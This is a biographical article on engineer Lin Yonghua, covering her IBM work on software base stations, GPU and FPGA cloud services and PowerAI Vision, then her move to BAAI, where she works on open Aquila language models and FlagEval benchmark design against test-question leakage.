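# Lin Yonghua: career from IBM's China research laboratory to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

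## Background, education and early research at IBM

Lin Yonghua (林咏华) is a computer engineer and the vice president and chief engineer of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute. She came to BAAI from IBM, where she was director of IBM China Research Lab and a Distinguished Engineer, one of the company's senior technical ranks. She worked first on mobile phone networks, then on AI systems, and later on large models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters). Developers train these models on very large amounts of data and can then use them for many tasks.

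At BAAI, Lin is responsible for a research centre for large models, research on AI systems and their basic software, and cooperation with industry, according to HKU ICB's *Ms Yonghua Lin*, a staff page at the University of Hong Kong, where she also lectures part-time. She started FlagOS, an open-source software stack that lets the same model run on AI chips from different makers. These chips are processors that run neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend series. She also chairs a standards group on evaluating large models at the IEEE, the international engineers' association, according to her speaker biography for PyTorch Day China (2025). Such evaluation relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks used to score each model. English sources differ on her second title. It is "CTO" on the Hong Kong page and "Chief Engineer", the closer translation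 of the Chinese 总工程师, in the conference biography.

Neither biography lists her degrees, her universities or the year she joined IBM. In July 2023, Tencent's technology news outlet, 腾讯科技 (2023), introduced her as having more than 20 years in the field, which would mean she started in 2003 at the latest.

### Radio signals in software

The reliable part of Lin's research record begins in 2008. *Yonghua Lin*, her entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists a conference paper from that year on the transmitter and receiver of a base station for WiMAX, a wireless broadband standard that competed with LTE to become the fourth generation of mobile networks. The entry also lists two papers from 2002, one of them on wireless signals. But it seems to mix several people with that name, since it includes work on heart ultrasound and on the statistics of incomplete data, so the 2002 papers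 are poor evidence of when she started.

Her first WiMAX papers dealt with individual steps in processing a radio signal. *Joint Timing and Frequency Offset Estimation Method for WiMAX OFDMA Ranging*, by Lin, Fan and colleagues, addressed ranging, the procedure that adjusts a phone's signal to match its base station. Phones are at different distances from the antenna, so their signals arrive at slightly different times and with very different strengths, and a nearby phone can drown out a distant one. During ranging, the phone sends a signal that the station knows in advance, the station measures the errors, and the phone corrects them. The method estimated timing and frequency errors together and was designed for several phones ranging at once.

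By 2009 the same small group in Beijing (Jianwen Chen, Qing Wang, Zhenbo Zhu and Lin) had published a framework for running WiMAX signal processing as software on Cell, a multicore processor. The same approach might let a bank of servers do the processing for many base stations.

### The wireless network cloud

A base station connects the phones in one area, a cell, to the rest of the network. When a phone transmits, the antenna picks up a radio wave and a converter turns it into a stream of numbers. The station then recovers the bits the phone sent from those numbers by estimating how the signal was distorted and correcting errors. Engineers call this part the physical layer, or PHY. The medium access control layer, or MAC, sits above it and decides which phone may send and when, packs data into frames or splits it across them, and encrypts it. The data then travels to the operator's core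 network, and data for the phone takes the same route in reverse.

Manufacturers built these functions into specialised chips using their own hardware designs, which made upgrades expensive. In March 2010 Lin was manager of IBM's Next Generation Network Appliance group. She told MIT Technology Review, for *Wireless Controlled from the Cloud* (2010), that base stations accounted for about 40 percent of a network's total cost and that an operator who upgraded had to replace almost all of that equipment. The article does not break down her 40 percent figure.

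IBM proposed a design called the wireless network cloud, which Lin described as first author, with Ling Shao, Zhenbo Zhu, Qing Wang and Ravie K. Sabhikhi, in *Wireless network cloud* (2010). Only the antenna and the electronics that convert its signal stay on the tower, in a unit called a remote radio head. The radio head sends the digitised but still undecoded signal over optical fibre to a data centre up to 40 kilometres away, where general-purpose servers do the work of both layers in software. Each running copy of that software is a virtual base station. To move from one wireless standard to the next, the operator would install a new program and leave most of the equipment in place.

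The other saving comes from pooling. A traditional base station needs enough computing capacity for the busiest hour in its own cell, and neighbouring cells can't use what it has spare. Lin's example was a business district, with heavy traffic by day and little in the evening, and a residential area with the opposite pattern. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each area needs ten units of computing at its peak and four at its quiet time. Two separate stations need twenty units in total. A shared pool needs only fourteen, because the peaks never coincide and the operator can shift computing from one area to the other. The real gain depends on how far apart the peaks are.

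Housing the stations in one building also makes them easier to coordinate. Neighbouring cells interfere with each other, and stations on separate towers exchange data too slowly to coordinate closely. Virtual stations in the same server room can exchange data almost at once, so they can coordinate their transmissions and hand a moving phone from one cell to the next more quickly. Shao, the laboratory's senior manager for system software and appliances, also expected the design to make it easier for network owners to manage the phone companies that have no network of their own and lease capacity from them.

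The architecture paper offered an analysis and design suggestions. The prototype had to deal with the three obstacles the paper identified: the amount of computing a virtual base station needs, the flow of data in and out of the servers, and the distribution of an accurate clock.

### The prototype

*Virtual Base Station Pool* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2010), which Lin co-wrote, described the system that the group then built. It divided the development of a full wireless network cloud into three steps: one base station running on an ordinary server, several stations sharing a pool of servers, and a large pool that assigns capacity on demand and charges operators for what they use. The group's prototype covered the first two steps.

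The hardware was two standard IBM x3650 servers running Linux, each with eight processor cores, and ordinary gigabit Ethernet links. Laptops served as phones. The radio head was the only non-standard part. Commercial radio heads of the time connected to base stations through interfaces that a normal server lacks, so the group designed one that connects by Ethernet.

The main difficulty was timing. The prototype used a form of WiMAX in which the base station and phones take turns on the same frequency, and all the stations in an area must switch between sending and receiving at the same instant, or they interfere with one another. A frame of data that reaches the radio head after its slot has begun is partly lost, and one that arrives too early causes delays further back in the chain. Specialised chips can keep to this schedule because they do nothing else, but a Linux server constantly interrupts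 one program to run another, and Ethernet adds irregular delays.

The group solved this by leaving the clock on the tower. The radio head gets the time from GPS, and shortly before each sending slot it sends the server a small packet as a starting signal. The server processes the frame and sends it back. The radio head measures how early or late the frame arrived and adjusts the timing of the next starting signal. Data from the phones needs no starting signal, because the server starts processing it whenever it arrives.

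On the server itself, the group changed the Linux kernel so that urgent tasks could interrupt routine ones, reset the priorities of the program's threads, moved all device interrupts to dedicated processor cores, and removed all nonessential background services. They then measured the delay between a packet's arrival at the server and its receipt by the base station program, and counted any delay more than 20 percent above the average as unacceptable. Before the changes, one packet in 7.45 exceeded that limit, compared with one in 172 afterwards. The worst delay fell from almost fourteen times the average to about one and a half times.

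Those ratios describe how steady packet delivery was. Zhu and colleagues point out that the processing deadline was a separate and far stricter requirement. At least 99.99 percent of frames had to finish processing within 5 milliseconds, the length of one frame. This allowed at most one late frame in 10,000, or one in every 50 seconds of transmission.

In tests of the MAC layer, one processor core could run four copies and still meet that requirement, and six cores could run 24. This even scaling came partly from the design. Running each copy as a separate process would have forced the operating system to manage a huge number of small tasks, so the group had one process serve many copies with a shared set of threads. The group also gave more threads and better hardware to the jobs with tight deadlines.

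An eight-core server would hold about four complete base stations, not 24, based on the group's tests, which ran one and then two at a time and used two cores for each. The physical layer requires much more computation, especially on the receiving side, where the software has to reconstruct a damaged signal. One core could process 51.27 megabits per second towards the phones but only 5.06 coming from them.

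The group also tried splitting a single base station across two servers, with the MAC layer on one and the physical layer on the other, so that an operator could run each layer on the type of processor that suits it. The split added about 3 milliseconds to a round trip of 25 to 40 milliseconds, which the group judged acceptable. For a final demonstration, they set up several virtual base stations on one server and ran internet phone calls, web browsing and a small-format video call over a real radio link.

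This is good evidence that an ordinary server could meet a radio network's timing requirements, which was reasonable to doubt in 2010. It is much weaker evidence for the economic case, because the experiments did not include moving capacity between districts or comparing the cost with that of conventional equipment. The paper also leaves to future work the problems of a large pool, such as a city with a thousand towers served from a handful of sites.

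Lin shares the credit with Zhu and Wang, who also worked in Beijing; Parul Gupta, Shivkumar Kalyanaraman and Smruti Sarangi at IBM's research laboratory in India; and Hubertus Franke at IBM Research in the United States. The paper's first page has the heading of a conference in Bertinoro, Italy, in May 2010, but dblp lists it under the 2011 edition of the same conference, Computing Frontiers. The later year is more likely to be right, because the paper cites a document from April 2010, only weeks before the Bertinoro meeting. Some version of the prototype existed by March 2010, since Lin was telling the press about it that month.

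### Reception and the parallel plan at China Mobile

The April 2010 document was a white paper from China Mobile, the country's leading mobile operator, on what it called C-RAN. Zhu and colleagues describe it as a similar vision from an operator's perspective, with the same expectation that cloud infrastructure would lower costs. IBM's architecture paper came out within weeks of it, in the January–February issue of the company's research journal, which appeared on 6 April. Lin's team was in talks that spring with Chinese mobile operators, which MIT Technology Review did not name. The ideas may have influenced each other, but the dates alone are not enough to tell, and it would be wrong to credit Lin's group with inventing C-RAN.

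Dipankar Raychaudhuri, who directed a wireless research laboratory at Rutgers University, told the magazine that the concept was "not totally new but rather a combination of familiar themes", though he saw it as part of an important trend towards working technology. The IBM group acknowledged an earlier proposal for scattered antennas with central computing, which had never become a working system. It also acknowledged a commercial product from Vanu that ran base stations on general-purpose processors for the less demanding second-generation networks. Its claim to novelty was therefore fairly narrow: the first working pool of virtual base stations, for a fourth-generation standard with strict timing.

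David Grace, of the University of York, raised a more substantial doubt. He accepted that software could do a base station's work, but was less convinced that it should run in a distant data centre, because the undecoded signal is much bulkier than the data it carries. A radio signal 10 megahertz wide, the most that the prototype's radio head could handle, needs at least ten million samples a second. Each sample is a pair of numbers, so with the prototype's 14-bit converter one antenna would produce at least 280 megabits per second, over a quarter of what a gigabit link can carry. The group replied that Ethernet was on its way to 100 gigabits per second and that bandwidth would cease to matter. That reply holds where an operator already has good fibre to its towers. Elsewhere, the operator has to weigh the cost of laying fibre against the savings on base stations, and the group conceded that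 links to the towers would remain a bottleneck in several parts of the world.

### Later wireless papers and the best paper awards

Lin continued her wireless research for some years after this. Her papers from 2011 to 2014 mostly concern networks whose users are machines: how a mobile network can admit very large numbers of connected devices, how to manage interference in the radio links of an electricity grid, and how to use software radio as a platform for the internet of things. Several of her co-authors on the base station work, including Wang and Shao, also co-wrote these papers. By 2016 she had moved on to servers, with papers on tuning IBM's POWER8 processor and a talk on offering reprogrammable chips as a cloud service.

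Her biographies list more than 50 patents, a place on Forbes China's 2019 list of 50 leading women in technology, and best paper awards from the ACM and the IEEE, the two main professional societies in computing. Her PyTorch Day China biography lists "multiple" such awards, but neither it nor her HKU ICB biography names the papers. One of them is probably *DNNBuilder* (2018), which describes a tool that automatically designs hardware for neural networks on reprogrammable chips. It appeared at ICCAD, a chip design conference that the two societies sponsor together.

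## AI systems at IBM and the directorship of the China laboratory

By January 2015 Lin was a Senior Technical Staff Member at IBM Research and senior manager of its Cloud Infrastructure group. She had worked on most of IBM's multicore processors, including Cell, and her team was running a cloud that let outsiders use the newest ones. Her work on this cloud led her from networks to AI, because it involved making scarce, hard-to-use chips available to many people at once.

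### The OpenPOWER research cloud

IBM had opened the design of its POWER processors to other companies under the name OpenPOWER, but most developers worked on servers with x86 processors, the type Intel makes, and had no POWER machine to try. In *SuperVessel*, Lin (2015) described a cloud that gave developers and students remote access to POWER machines. IBM Research China had built it with IBM's systems laboratory in China and outside partners. A little over three months after its launch, it had users from more than 30 universities. IBM later told a conference in Beijing that SuperVessel had attracted thousands of users in six months, according to Enterprise Times' *SuperVessel open access cloud for OpenPOWER*.

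SuperVessel also offered accelerators, chips that do certain calculations much faster than an ordinary processor. These included GPUs, which perform thousands of similar calculations at once, and FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), whose circuits a developer can reconfigure after manufacture to suit a particular task. Every POWER8 server in the cloud had an FPGA attached, according to TechRadar's *IBM unveils POWER8-based cloud for students and developers*.

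In the conference slides *Cloud for Cognitive Computing*, Lin (2017) reported how much neural networks gained from these chips. Finding the objects in one image with VGG16, a large network, took 41.95 seconds on an ordinary processor and 0.24 seconds on a GPU, making the GPU 175 times faster. For a smaller network, the GPU was 125 times faster. For sorting images into categories, adding an FPGA made the whole system 2.5 to 8 times as cost-efficient.

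But a single task left most of such a chip unused. The VGG16 task, at about 15,000 images an hour, used only 7 percent of an Nvidia K80's memory. An FPGA that classified 300,000 images an hour used 8 percent of its arithmetic units and 9 percent of its memory blocks. Lin therefore had users share the chips, much as the wireless network cloud had shared servers between districts. The memory figure overstates how many users can share a GPU, because programs also compete for its computing time, and fourteen users at 7 percent each would not all get full speed. On an FPGA, separate circuits can run side by side.

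OpenStack, the open-source software that managed the cloud, allocated processors, memory and disk space. Lin's team extended it to allocate accelerators too. A developer uploaded a finished circuit design, and OpenStack stored it in its catalogue of disk images. When a user asked for a virtual machine with that accelerator, the scheduler picked a server with a suitable FPGA, and the system loaded the design into part of the chip. The team did similar work for GPUs, including more than 3,000 lines of code for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers.

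IBM opened the FPGA service in April 2015, and according to Lin's slides, it was the first in any cloud. By June 2017, more than 200 people had built accelerators on it, and more than 10,000 had used applications running on those accelerators. The second figure is for database acceleration, so it is poor evidence of demand for AI.

Designing circuits remained a specialist skill. In April 2016 Xilinx (2016), which made the FPGAs, announced that SuperVessel users could write their programs in C or C++ and Xilinx's tools would convert them into circuits. Lin's team went further for neural networks with AccDNN, a tool that required no hardware programming. A developer trained a network on GPUs and gave AccDNN the trained weights and the file describing the network. AccDNN generated the circuit description, which standard software turned into a file to load onto the FPGA. *DNNBuilder*, the 2018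 paper Lin co-wrote, describes a tool that automates the same job.

### "AI for AI" and PowerAI Vision

In her 2023 interview with Tencent Tech, Lin said that from 2014–2015 she led work at IBM on "AI for AI", using AI to do the work of the engineers who design and train neural networks. IBM launched the resulting computer vision platform worldwide in 2017. Lin said she had wanted it to replace algorithm engineers because few people then had real experience with deep learning. She said IBM advertised it as removing the need for these expensive staff.

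Lin did not name the product in that interview, but her March 2018 slides, *Infuse AI into Your Enterprise*, present PowerAI Vision as the product of "AI for AI". At the time, a company that wanted to recognise something in images could either use a ready-made online service, whose fixed abilities often did not fit an industrial problem, or hire experts to build a model. PowerAI Vision was for companies that could do neither, and IBM's product documentation describes its users as people with limited deep-learning skills.

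The user first supplied images and defined the task, which might be classification, which sorts whole images into categories, or object detection, which also locates each object. Labelling the images is often the slowest part of the work, so the user labelled only a small number by hand. The system learned from those and labelled the rest, and a person checked the results. According to Lin's slides, this cut labour by a factor of 10 to 50.

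The user next picked a base model, a network already trained on similar images, and the system trained it further on the company's own data. Using a network trained for one task as the starting point for another is called transfer learning. A network trained on a large collection of photographs can already pick out edges, textures and shapes, so it needs far fewer examples to learn what a scratch looks like than a network that starts from random numbers. The benefit shrinks if the new images look very different from the old ones, so the choice of base model mattered.

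Transfer learning made small data sets usable, and PowerAI Vision could enlarge them through data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images, such as rotated or flipped ones. In one example on the slides, 157 original images of brain haemorrhages were enough to reach 97.9 percent accuracy.

The system then chose the training settings, such as how far each training step adjusts the network. Engineers normally set these by experience and repeated trials, but PowerAI Vision tuned 18 of them automatically. In a test on detecting helmets and safety vests, tuning improved performance by more than 6 percent over fixed default settings, and it could reach the same accuracy in less than a third of the training time. A beginner would therefore do better with automatic tuning than with the defaults. Showing that it could replace an engineer would require a comparison with settings chosen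 by an experienced engineer.

Finally, the system packaged the trained model with its image-preparation steps and provided an interface that the company's ordinary programmers could call from their own software. The model could run on the company's servers or on small devices near the camera, and the system could generate an FPGA circuit automatically if needed. Lin drew on her years in mobile networks to argue for running the model near the camera. She estimated that classifying an image takes about 1,260 operations per bit of data, while sending and receiving that bit over a 4G network takes about 2,300. The comparison is rough because the phone network does part of the transmission work and uses specialised chips for it, but it suggests that sending every image to a data centre is wasteful.

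Her main factory example was chip manufacturing. To make a chip, a manufacturer coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive layer, exposes it to a pattern of light and develops it, which leaves openings in the coating. Inspectors then look for openings of the wrong size, contamination, holes and scratches, and send faulty wafers back to repeat the process. With IBM's system, importing the images took 15 minutes, labelling them took 5 and training the model took 10. The model was 94.5 percent accurate.

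Half an hour is an impressively short time to produce a working model, but the accuracy figure is hard to judge without knowing how common the defects were. If 5 images in 100 showed a defect, a program that passed every wafer would be 95 percent accurate without catching any defects. The slides don't state how many faulty wafers the system missed or how many good ones it rejected, both of which a factory needs to know. In a medical example, the system learned from 13 labelled objects and then detected 227 dividing cells in 207 files, but the slides also don't state how many of those detections were correct.

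Lin later said that slow machinery had limited the software's use in factories. She told Tencent Tech that computer vision had long ago solved the difficult problems of defect detection, but that a robot hand needed several seconds to grasp an item the software had checked in 10 milliseconds, making the whole system far less efficient than a human worker. She used this to explain why AI was replacing office workers sooner than manual workers, and called for faster progress in mechanical control and materials. Her point applies mainly to jobs where a machine has to pick up the item, and not to inspections that only alert a person.

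### Ranks and the directorship

Lin probably joined IBM in 2002 or 2003, since her biographies list 12 years there by January 2015 and 15 by June 2017. Her responsibilities grew from one group to a field of research and then to a laboratory.

| Date | Post | Work |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | Manager, Next Generation Network Appliance group | Base stations in software |
| January 2015 | Senior Technical Staff Member; senior manager, Cloud Infrastructure group | SuperVessel |
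| June 2017 | Technical director of cognitive systems | Led this field across IBM Research, and systems and cloud research at the China laboratory |
| March 2018 | Distinguished Engineer; technical director of AI systems research | Led AI systems work across IBM |
| Probably after March 2018, until 2019 at the latest | Director, IBM China Research Lab | Headed the laboratory |

Each date is that of the document that gives the title, so she may have held some of the posts earlier. "Cognitive" was IBM's usual word for AI at the time, so the change between her 2017 and 2018 titles may be little more than a new name. In 2017 she was also responsible for building and running IBM's cognitive services in China on Bluemix, its commercial cloud.

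The start of her directorship is harder to date. Her slides from March 2018 give her two other titles but not this one, so she probably did not hold it yet. According to *Women To Watch At GITEX Global 2021*, a magazine profile (Pupic, 2021), she spent 16 years at IBM and had left by the time she founded her own company in 2019. If both sources are right, she ran the laboratory for less than two years. None of her biographies names the director before her.

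The laboratory was one of twelve that IBM had worldwide. *IBM to Shake Up China R&D Labs to Focus on AI* (Qian, 2021) lists the laboratory's fields in its last years as industrial solutions, cognitive computing, computing as a service and the internet of things. Lin's directorship fell within that period, but the list does not show which projects she started or changed. In January 2019 IBM opened a new headquarters in Shanghai with space for the research laboratory and its two sister units, the China Development Lab and the China Systems Lab (*IBM opens headquarters with R&D centers in Shanghai*, China Daily, 2019).

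Her patent count rose from more than 40 in January 2015 to about 50 in June 2017. Forbes China included her in a list on 31 May 2019.

### The closure of the laboratory

IBM closed the China Research Lab in January 2021, more than a year after Lin left. Dong Xie, IBM's chief technology officer for Greater China, was its director by October 2020, according to a conference biography in the IEEE Computer Society's *Keynotes*.

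IBM avoided announcing the closure directly. Rumours appeared on the social network Weibo on 23 January 2021, and the news outlet Ifeng reported the next day that the laboratory had shut. An IBM insider told Qian that the company was reorganising all its R&D units in China under Xie. IBM then sent a statement to Global Times, whose *IBM to reshuffle R&D approach for Chinese market* (2021) noted that the statement did not expressly deny the closure. It said that IBM would rely on the China Development Lab and the China Systems Lab, and left out the research laboratory. Apple Daily's *IBM quietly closes 25-year China research center* (2021) treated IBM's response as confirmation. Three years later, Yicai Global's *IBM to Shut China R&D Division, Impacting 1,000 Jobs* dated the closure to January 2021 without qualification.

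That later article was about a separate decision. In August 2024 IBM said it would disband the China Development Lab and the China Systems Lab, cutting more than 1,000 jobs. Qian (2025) reported in *IBM Shuts Down China R&D Division* that a remaining entity, IBM China Ventures, closed on 1 March 2025. Lin never headed any of these units.

### V-Origin Technology

Between IBM and BAAI, Lin ran V-Origin Technology, a company she founded in 2019 that applied computer vision to farming. She was still its chief executive in September 2021. Its main product traced goods to their origin. Most such systems rely on a code printed on the packaging, but a fraudster can copy the code or reuse the packaging. V-Origin used the product's own surface as the label, according to Analytics Insight's *Yong Hua Lin*. Its software matched the natural texture of each item, such as compressed Pu'er tea, meat or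 rubber, to a digital identity. The company kept the records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is difficult to alter.

Matching the texture can prove that a cake of tea is the one somebody registered, but not that they registered it honestly. V-Origin therefore added chemical measurements and planned to use a model trained on many of them to identify where a product came from, such as the mountain where the tea grew. The company began selling in 2020 and, according to the largely promotional profile, had more than 100 agricultural companies as users within a year.

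Lin also hoped to use AI in manufacturing. She told Pupic that fewer young people wanted to work in factories, and that she wanted to find out whether smart machines could replace people there entirely and whether a machine could learn what experienced workers know.

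## The move to BAAI: open language models and model evaluation

Lin moved to BAAI between September 2021, when she was still running V-Origin, and 20 June 2023, when she lectured in Shanghai as the institute's vice president and chief engineer. Her biographies for PyTorch Day China and HKU ICB include no starting date or earlier post there, so it is unclear whether she arrived with those titles.

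BAAI was already building very large models. Its Wu Dao 2.0, from 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, according to a timeline from Tsinghua University's KEG research group. By June 2023 the institute had nearly 200 full-time researchers and a collection of Chinese text that it had been adding to since 2019, according to the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报's account of the lecture, *大模型引领AI新十年，如何潮涨不落* (2023). Lin compared products such as ChatGPT to the tip of an iceberg and described BAAI's job as the part under the water: base models, training data, tests, and software for running models on different makers' chips. BAAI would release all of it on terms that allowed commercial use.

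### Why large models are hard to correct

At IBM, Lin had worked on products such as PowerAI Vision. She told Tencent Tech in July 2023 that one GPU server could train an image model with millions or tens of millions of parameters in two or three days. If the result was poor, her team simply changed the data or the algorithm and tried again.

Lin compared training a large model to steering a ship that is too big to turn quickly. Training takes at least two to three months, and the team has to make its most important choices before it starts. These include which texts to use and in what proportions, the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes, and the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the parameters at each step. A bad choice may only become obvious weeks later. The team must then start again or go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier.

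Training several versions side by side would reduce the risk, but few institutes can afford it. Lin said a team might have 64 servers to train one model with tens of billions of parameters, but could hardly run several such clusters at once to compare methods. She put the total cost of a 30-billion-parameter model, including data, testing and staff, at about 20 million yuan, and the cost of computing alone at 100,000 yuan a day. At that rate, a team that restarts after a month loses 3 million yuan of computing.

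BAAI therefore tested its models throughout training. The team listed the abilities that a model should have, then built the training and the tests around that list. Every day it tested at least two checkpoints and tracked the score for each ability. If one score fell behind, the team could change the training data or settings before training ended. Over two to three months, this comes to at least 120 tested versions of a single model.

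Automatic tests work well for questions with one right answer, but not for judging an essay or a conversation. Once training had stabilized, BAAI moved on to instruction tuning, which trains the model on specific tasks and requests. At this stage it used human judges and also tried ChatGPT as an assistant judge. A red team of people who had not helped build the model then tested the best version by acting as users and asking it trick questions and malicious ones.

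Daily testing can catch a fault early but doesn't explain it, and Lin admitted that the team still found it hard to predict what a model would be able to do after two months. Daily testing also makes a developer's own scores less trustworthy, because a team that adjusts its model whenever a score drops will end up with a model that suits those particular tests. Lin said in her lecture that BAAI's new chat model had performed best in the latest tests with about half as much training data as other models. BAAI had built both the tests and the model, so a comparison by an outside group would be better evidence.

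### Aquila and the case for open release

That chat model, AquilaChat, was part of Aquila (悟道·天鹰), the family of Chinese-English language models that BAAI had just released. The base model, Aquila-7B, has 7 billion parameters, 1/250 as many as Wu Dao 2.0. AquilaChat is an instruction-tuned version of the base model, and a third model writes computer code.

The small size let AquilaChat run on modest hardware. BAAI stored each parameter in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which reduced the space needed for the 7 billion parameters from 14 gigabytes to 3.5. The whole model fitted into 4 gigabytes of memory, and Lin pointed out that Chinese chips for small devices already had 8. However, rounding the parameters so coarsely can make the answers worse.

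Lin expected large models to coexist for the next ten years with the kind of small models she had worked on at IBM, and she thought small models could use techniques from large ones. Her example was a vision model based on the Transformer, the network design behind large language models. It was about as accurate as an older type of network, but needed a quarter less memory in training and took 58 percent as long to produce a result.

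Her case for releasing Aquila openly began with a count of the open language models that other developers had released in the first five months of 2023:

| | Foreign | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Open language models | 39 | 11 |
| Licensed for commercial use | 16 | 1 |
| Base models | 5 | 2 |

The last row mattered most to her because of how she expected companies to use the technology. A company can steer a finished model with prompts, but the model retains nothing between requests, so the company has to resend a growing list of instructions each time. Instruction tuning avoids this. For specialist industries, Lin recommended first training the base model further on texts from the company's own field. She compared the base model to an undergraduate, the specialist training to graduate school and the instruction tuning to training for a job. To do all this freely, a company needs a copy of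 the base model and a licence to sell what it makes from it.

The two Chinese base models, Fudan University's MOSS and Tsinghua's CPM-Bee, did not allow commercial use, and neither did Meta's LLaMA. In early June, according to Lin, BAAI was the only Chinese developer offering a mainstream bilingual base model that companies could use commercially. Without one, she argued, every company would have to build its own. She estimated that ten companies that each built a 30-billion-parameter model would spend 200 million yuan on largely the same work. She advised start-ups not to try unless they had plenty of money, skill and computing power. She also argued that a base model had to learn from Chinese text directly, because much of the knowledge in it would be lost in translation.

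The argument about waste is convincing for companies that only want to use a model. It is weaker for research, where ten teams trying different methods may find something that one team would miss. Lin's case also left out misuse. A developer cannot take back a model once other people have copies, and anyone who can tune it for an industry can also tune it to drop its safeguards. The risk was modest for a 7-billion-parameter model in 2023, but it grows as models improve. Lin told Tencent Tech that neither open nor closed release was right or wrong in itself, and that each institution should decide according to its own nature.

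She warned companies that language models hallucinate, generating false statements that sound confident, and that they forget much of their training text. She said hallucination hardly matters in casual chat but could be fatal in medicine, law or finance. A model trained on a text only two or three times retains a few percent of it, so a company might train a model on its own documents and find that it had learned little. For both problems, she recommended having the model look up facts in an outside database before it answers, though she said this could not prevent every hallucination. She thought forgetting would also make copyright problems less serious, but a few percent of an enormous training set is still a lot of text.

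BAAI has since broadened its work. By its 2024 conference, it was presenting models for robots and biology as well as language, according to Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024). In June 2026 it presented foundation models including a multimodal model, one for drug discovery and one for neuroscience, according to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体，图灵奖得主：2050机器智能将主宰世界* (2026).

### FlagEval and training for the exam

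Lin was wary of high test scores because of what had happened in computer vision. From 2010, researchers competed every year to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, into 1,000 categories. In 2015 a network called ResNet had an error rate of 3.57 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for people. Start-ups adapted ResNet, climbed the rankings and used their position to raise money. Lin said that more than 4,000 AI companies worldwide received funding in 2017, the peak year, but only 600 to 700 did in 2020.

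She blamed investors and founders for chasing scores. Face recognition, number-plate recognition and factory inspection became widely used, but many other applications were not accurate or robust enough. The fall in funding is consistent with her explanation but does not prove it, because investors may also have put their money into fewer, larger companies. She feared that the same would happen with large language models.

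By mid-2023, FlagEval (天秤), BAAI's platform for testing large models, had 22 test sets in Chinese and English, with more than 80,000 questions. Lin described four stages in the development of such tests. In the first, which lasted decades, researchers mainly tested whether a model understood text or images. In the second, they had to judge what it generated, which required human evaluators, whose opinions differ. The third stage covered knowledge and reasoning. The fourth covered the human mind, including emotion, and BAAI planned to bring in psychologists for it.

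Tencent Tech asked Lin whether developers would cheat by training for the exam. She replied that BAAI had published FlagEval's practice questions so that developers could connect their models to the system, but kept the exam questions secret. Developers had to upload their models to BAAI, which ran the exam itself. Each exam used about 20,000 of the 80,000 questions, and BAAI regularly replaced the exam questions.

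The upload rule is the strongest part of this design, because a developer who sees only a score cannot copy the questions into the training data. But it depends on developers handing over their models, and a company that sells access to a secret model has good reason to refuse. BAAI could test such a model over the internet, but the questions would then reach the company's servers.

Keeping a question secret also fails if it was public before BAAI collected it. In her June lecture, Lin said that many of the exam questions people used to test models had already leaked into the training text, which distorted the results. Replacing questions regularly helps only if the new ones have never been public.

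A developer can also learn something from scores alone, by submitting many versions of a model and keeping the best. Changing the questions makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. If BAAI picked each exam's 20,000 questions at random from the same 80,000, any two exams would share about 5,000.

Lin's other reply was that BAAI kept widening the range of abilities it tested. If developers had to improve their models in every respect to get a better score, she said, that was the result BAAI wanted. Broader testing discourages developers from training for one narrow skill, but it does little to prevent memorisation, since a model can memorise answers in 22 subjects as well as in one. Her own example from computer vision also counts against her reply, because ImageNet was a broad test with 1,000 categories, yet success on it did not carry over to most practical uses.

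Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. LLMEval, an evaluation project, takes its questions from sources that are not publicly available, such as undergraduate homework and university exams, because public tests can easily end up in developers' training data. This supports Lin's decision to keep the test questions secret, and adds the condition that they must also be new to the model.

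FlagEval now covers much more than text. A copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, includes a roadmap for 2025–2026 and lists tests for language, images, audio and combinations of these. It also lists recordings of elderly people's and children's speech for use with speech recognition, and a data set for locating exactly where a model hallucinates in a dialogue. BAAI also runs an arena where users compare the output of two systems side by side, including image and video generators. The arena's users are mainly Chinese, and its results differ from those of the better-known LM Arena. Users bring their own questions, so there is no fixed set of test questions that could leak, but they may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one.

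### The IEEE working group

The IEEE approved P3419, the project of Lin's working group, on 21 September 2023. According to the IEEE project page, *Standard for Large Language Model Evaluation*, the planned standard would sort tests by capability, task and metric, under the headings of versatility, intelligence, efficiency and safety. It would cover base models, methods of training and tuning, and models that handle images or sound. Like FlagEval, it would include both automatic scoring and human judgement.

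In January 2026 the group had still not published a standard. It is easy to confuse with another IEEE working group, chaired by Dahua Lin, which produced the *Standard for Framework and Process for Large-Scale Deep Learning Model Evaluation* (2025). The IEEE approved Dahua Lin's project less than three months before Yonghua Lin's, and approved the finished standard on 10 September 2025.

### Views on risk and values

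Tencent Tech asked Lin in July 2023 whether it was time to put the brakes on large models. She said the models were not yet powerful enough to need it, especially the Chinese ones, which still had many technical weaknesses. She thought that braking too early might even create a bubble, and that the important thing was to regulate how people used the models.

Lin's most worrying example came from an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a character watches a security camera's picture of an empty room while somebody is actually walking in. Lin said the scene made her hair stand on end because she knew it was possible. An attacker breaks into the camera and removes the person from each frame, and if this adds less than 100 milliseconds of delay, a viewer can't tell. Small vision models could already do this, so the danger had little to do with large models. Switching off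 the cameras would not help, because people need them, and Lin said she did not even know how one would stop such an attack.

The example supports her view that power alone is a poor measure of danger, and that a limit on large models would miss some serious harms. But it also shows that rules on use are weak, since someone who breaks into a camera is already ignoring the law. Lin hoped for technical defences, and believed researchers could deal with such risks if they took them seriously. Face recognition systems already checked angle, movement and light to tell a living person from a video.

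She also asked whether developers could build truth, goodness and beauty into a model during its base training. The usual method, alignment, corrects a model's values after it has learned from a huge amount of good and bad text. Lin had given part of an answer in a lecture a few weeks earlier, when she said that a base model gets its values from its training text, so the text has to be clean. More than 99 percent of Aquila's Chinese text came from websites in China. By her count, only 17 percent of the Chinese-language sources in Common Crawl, a web collection that many developers use, were in China.

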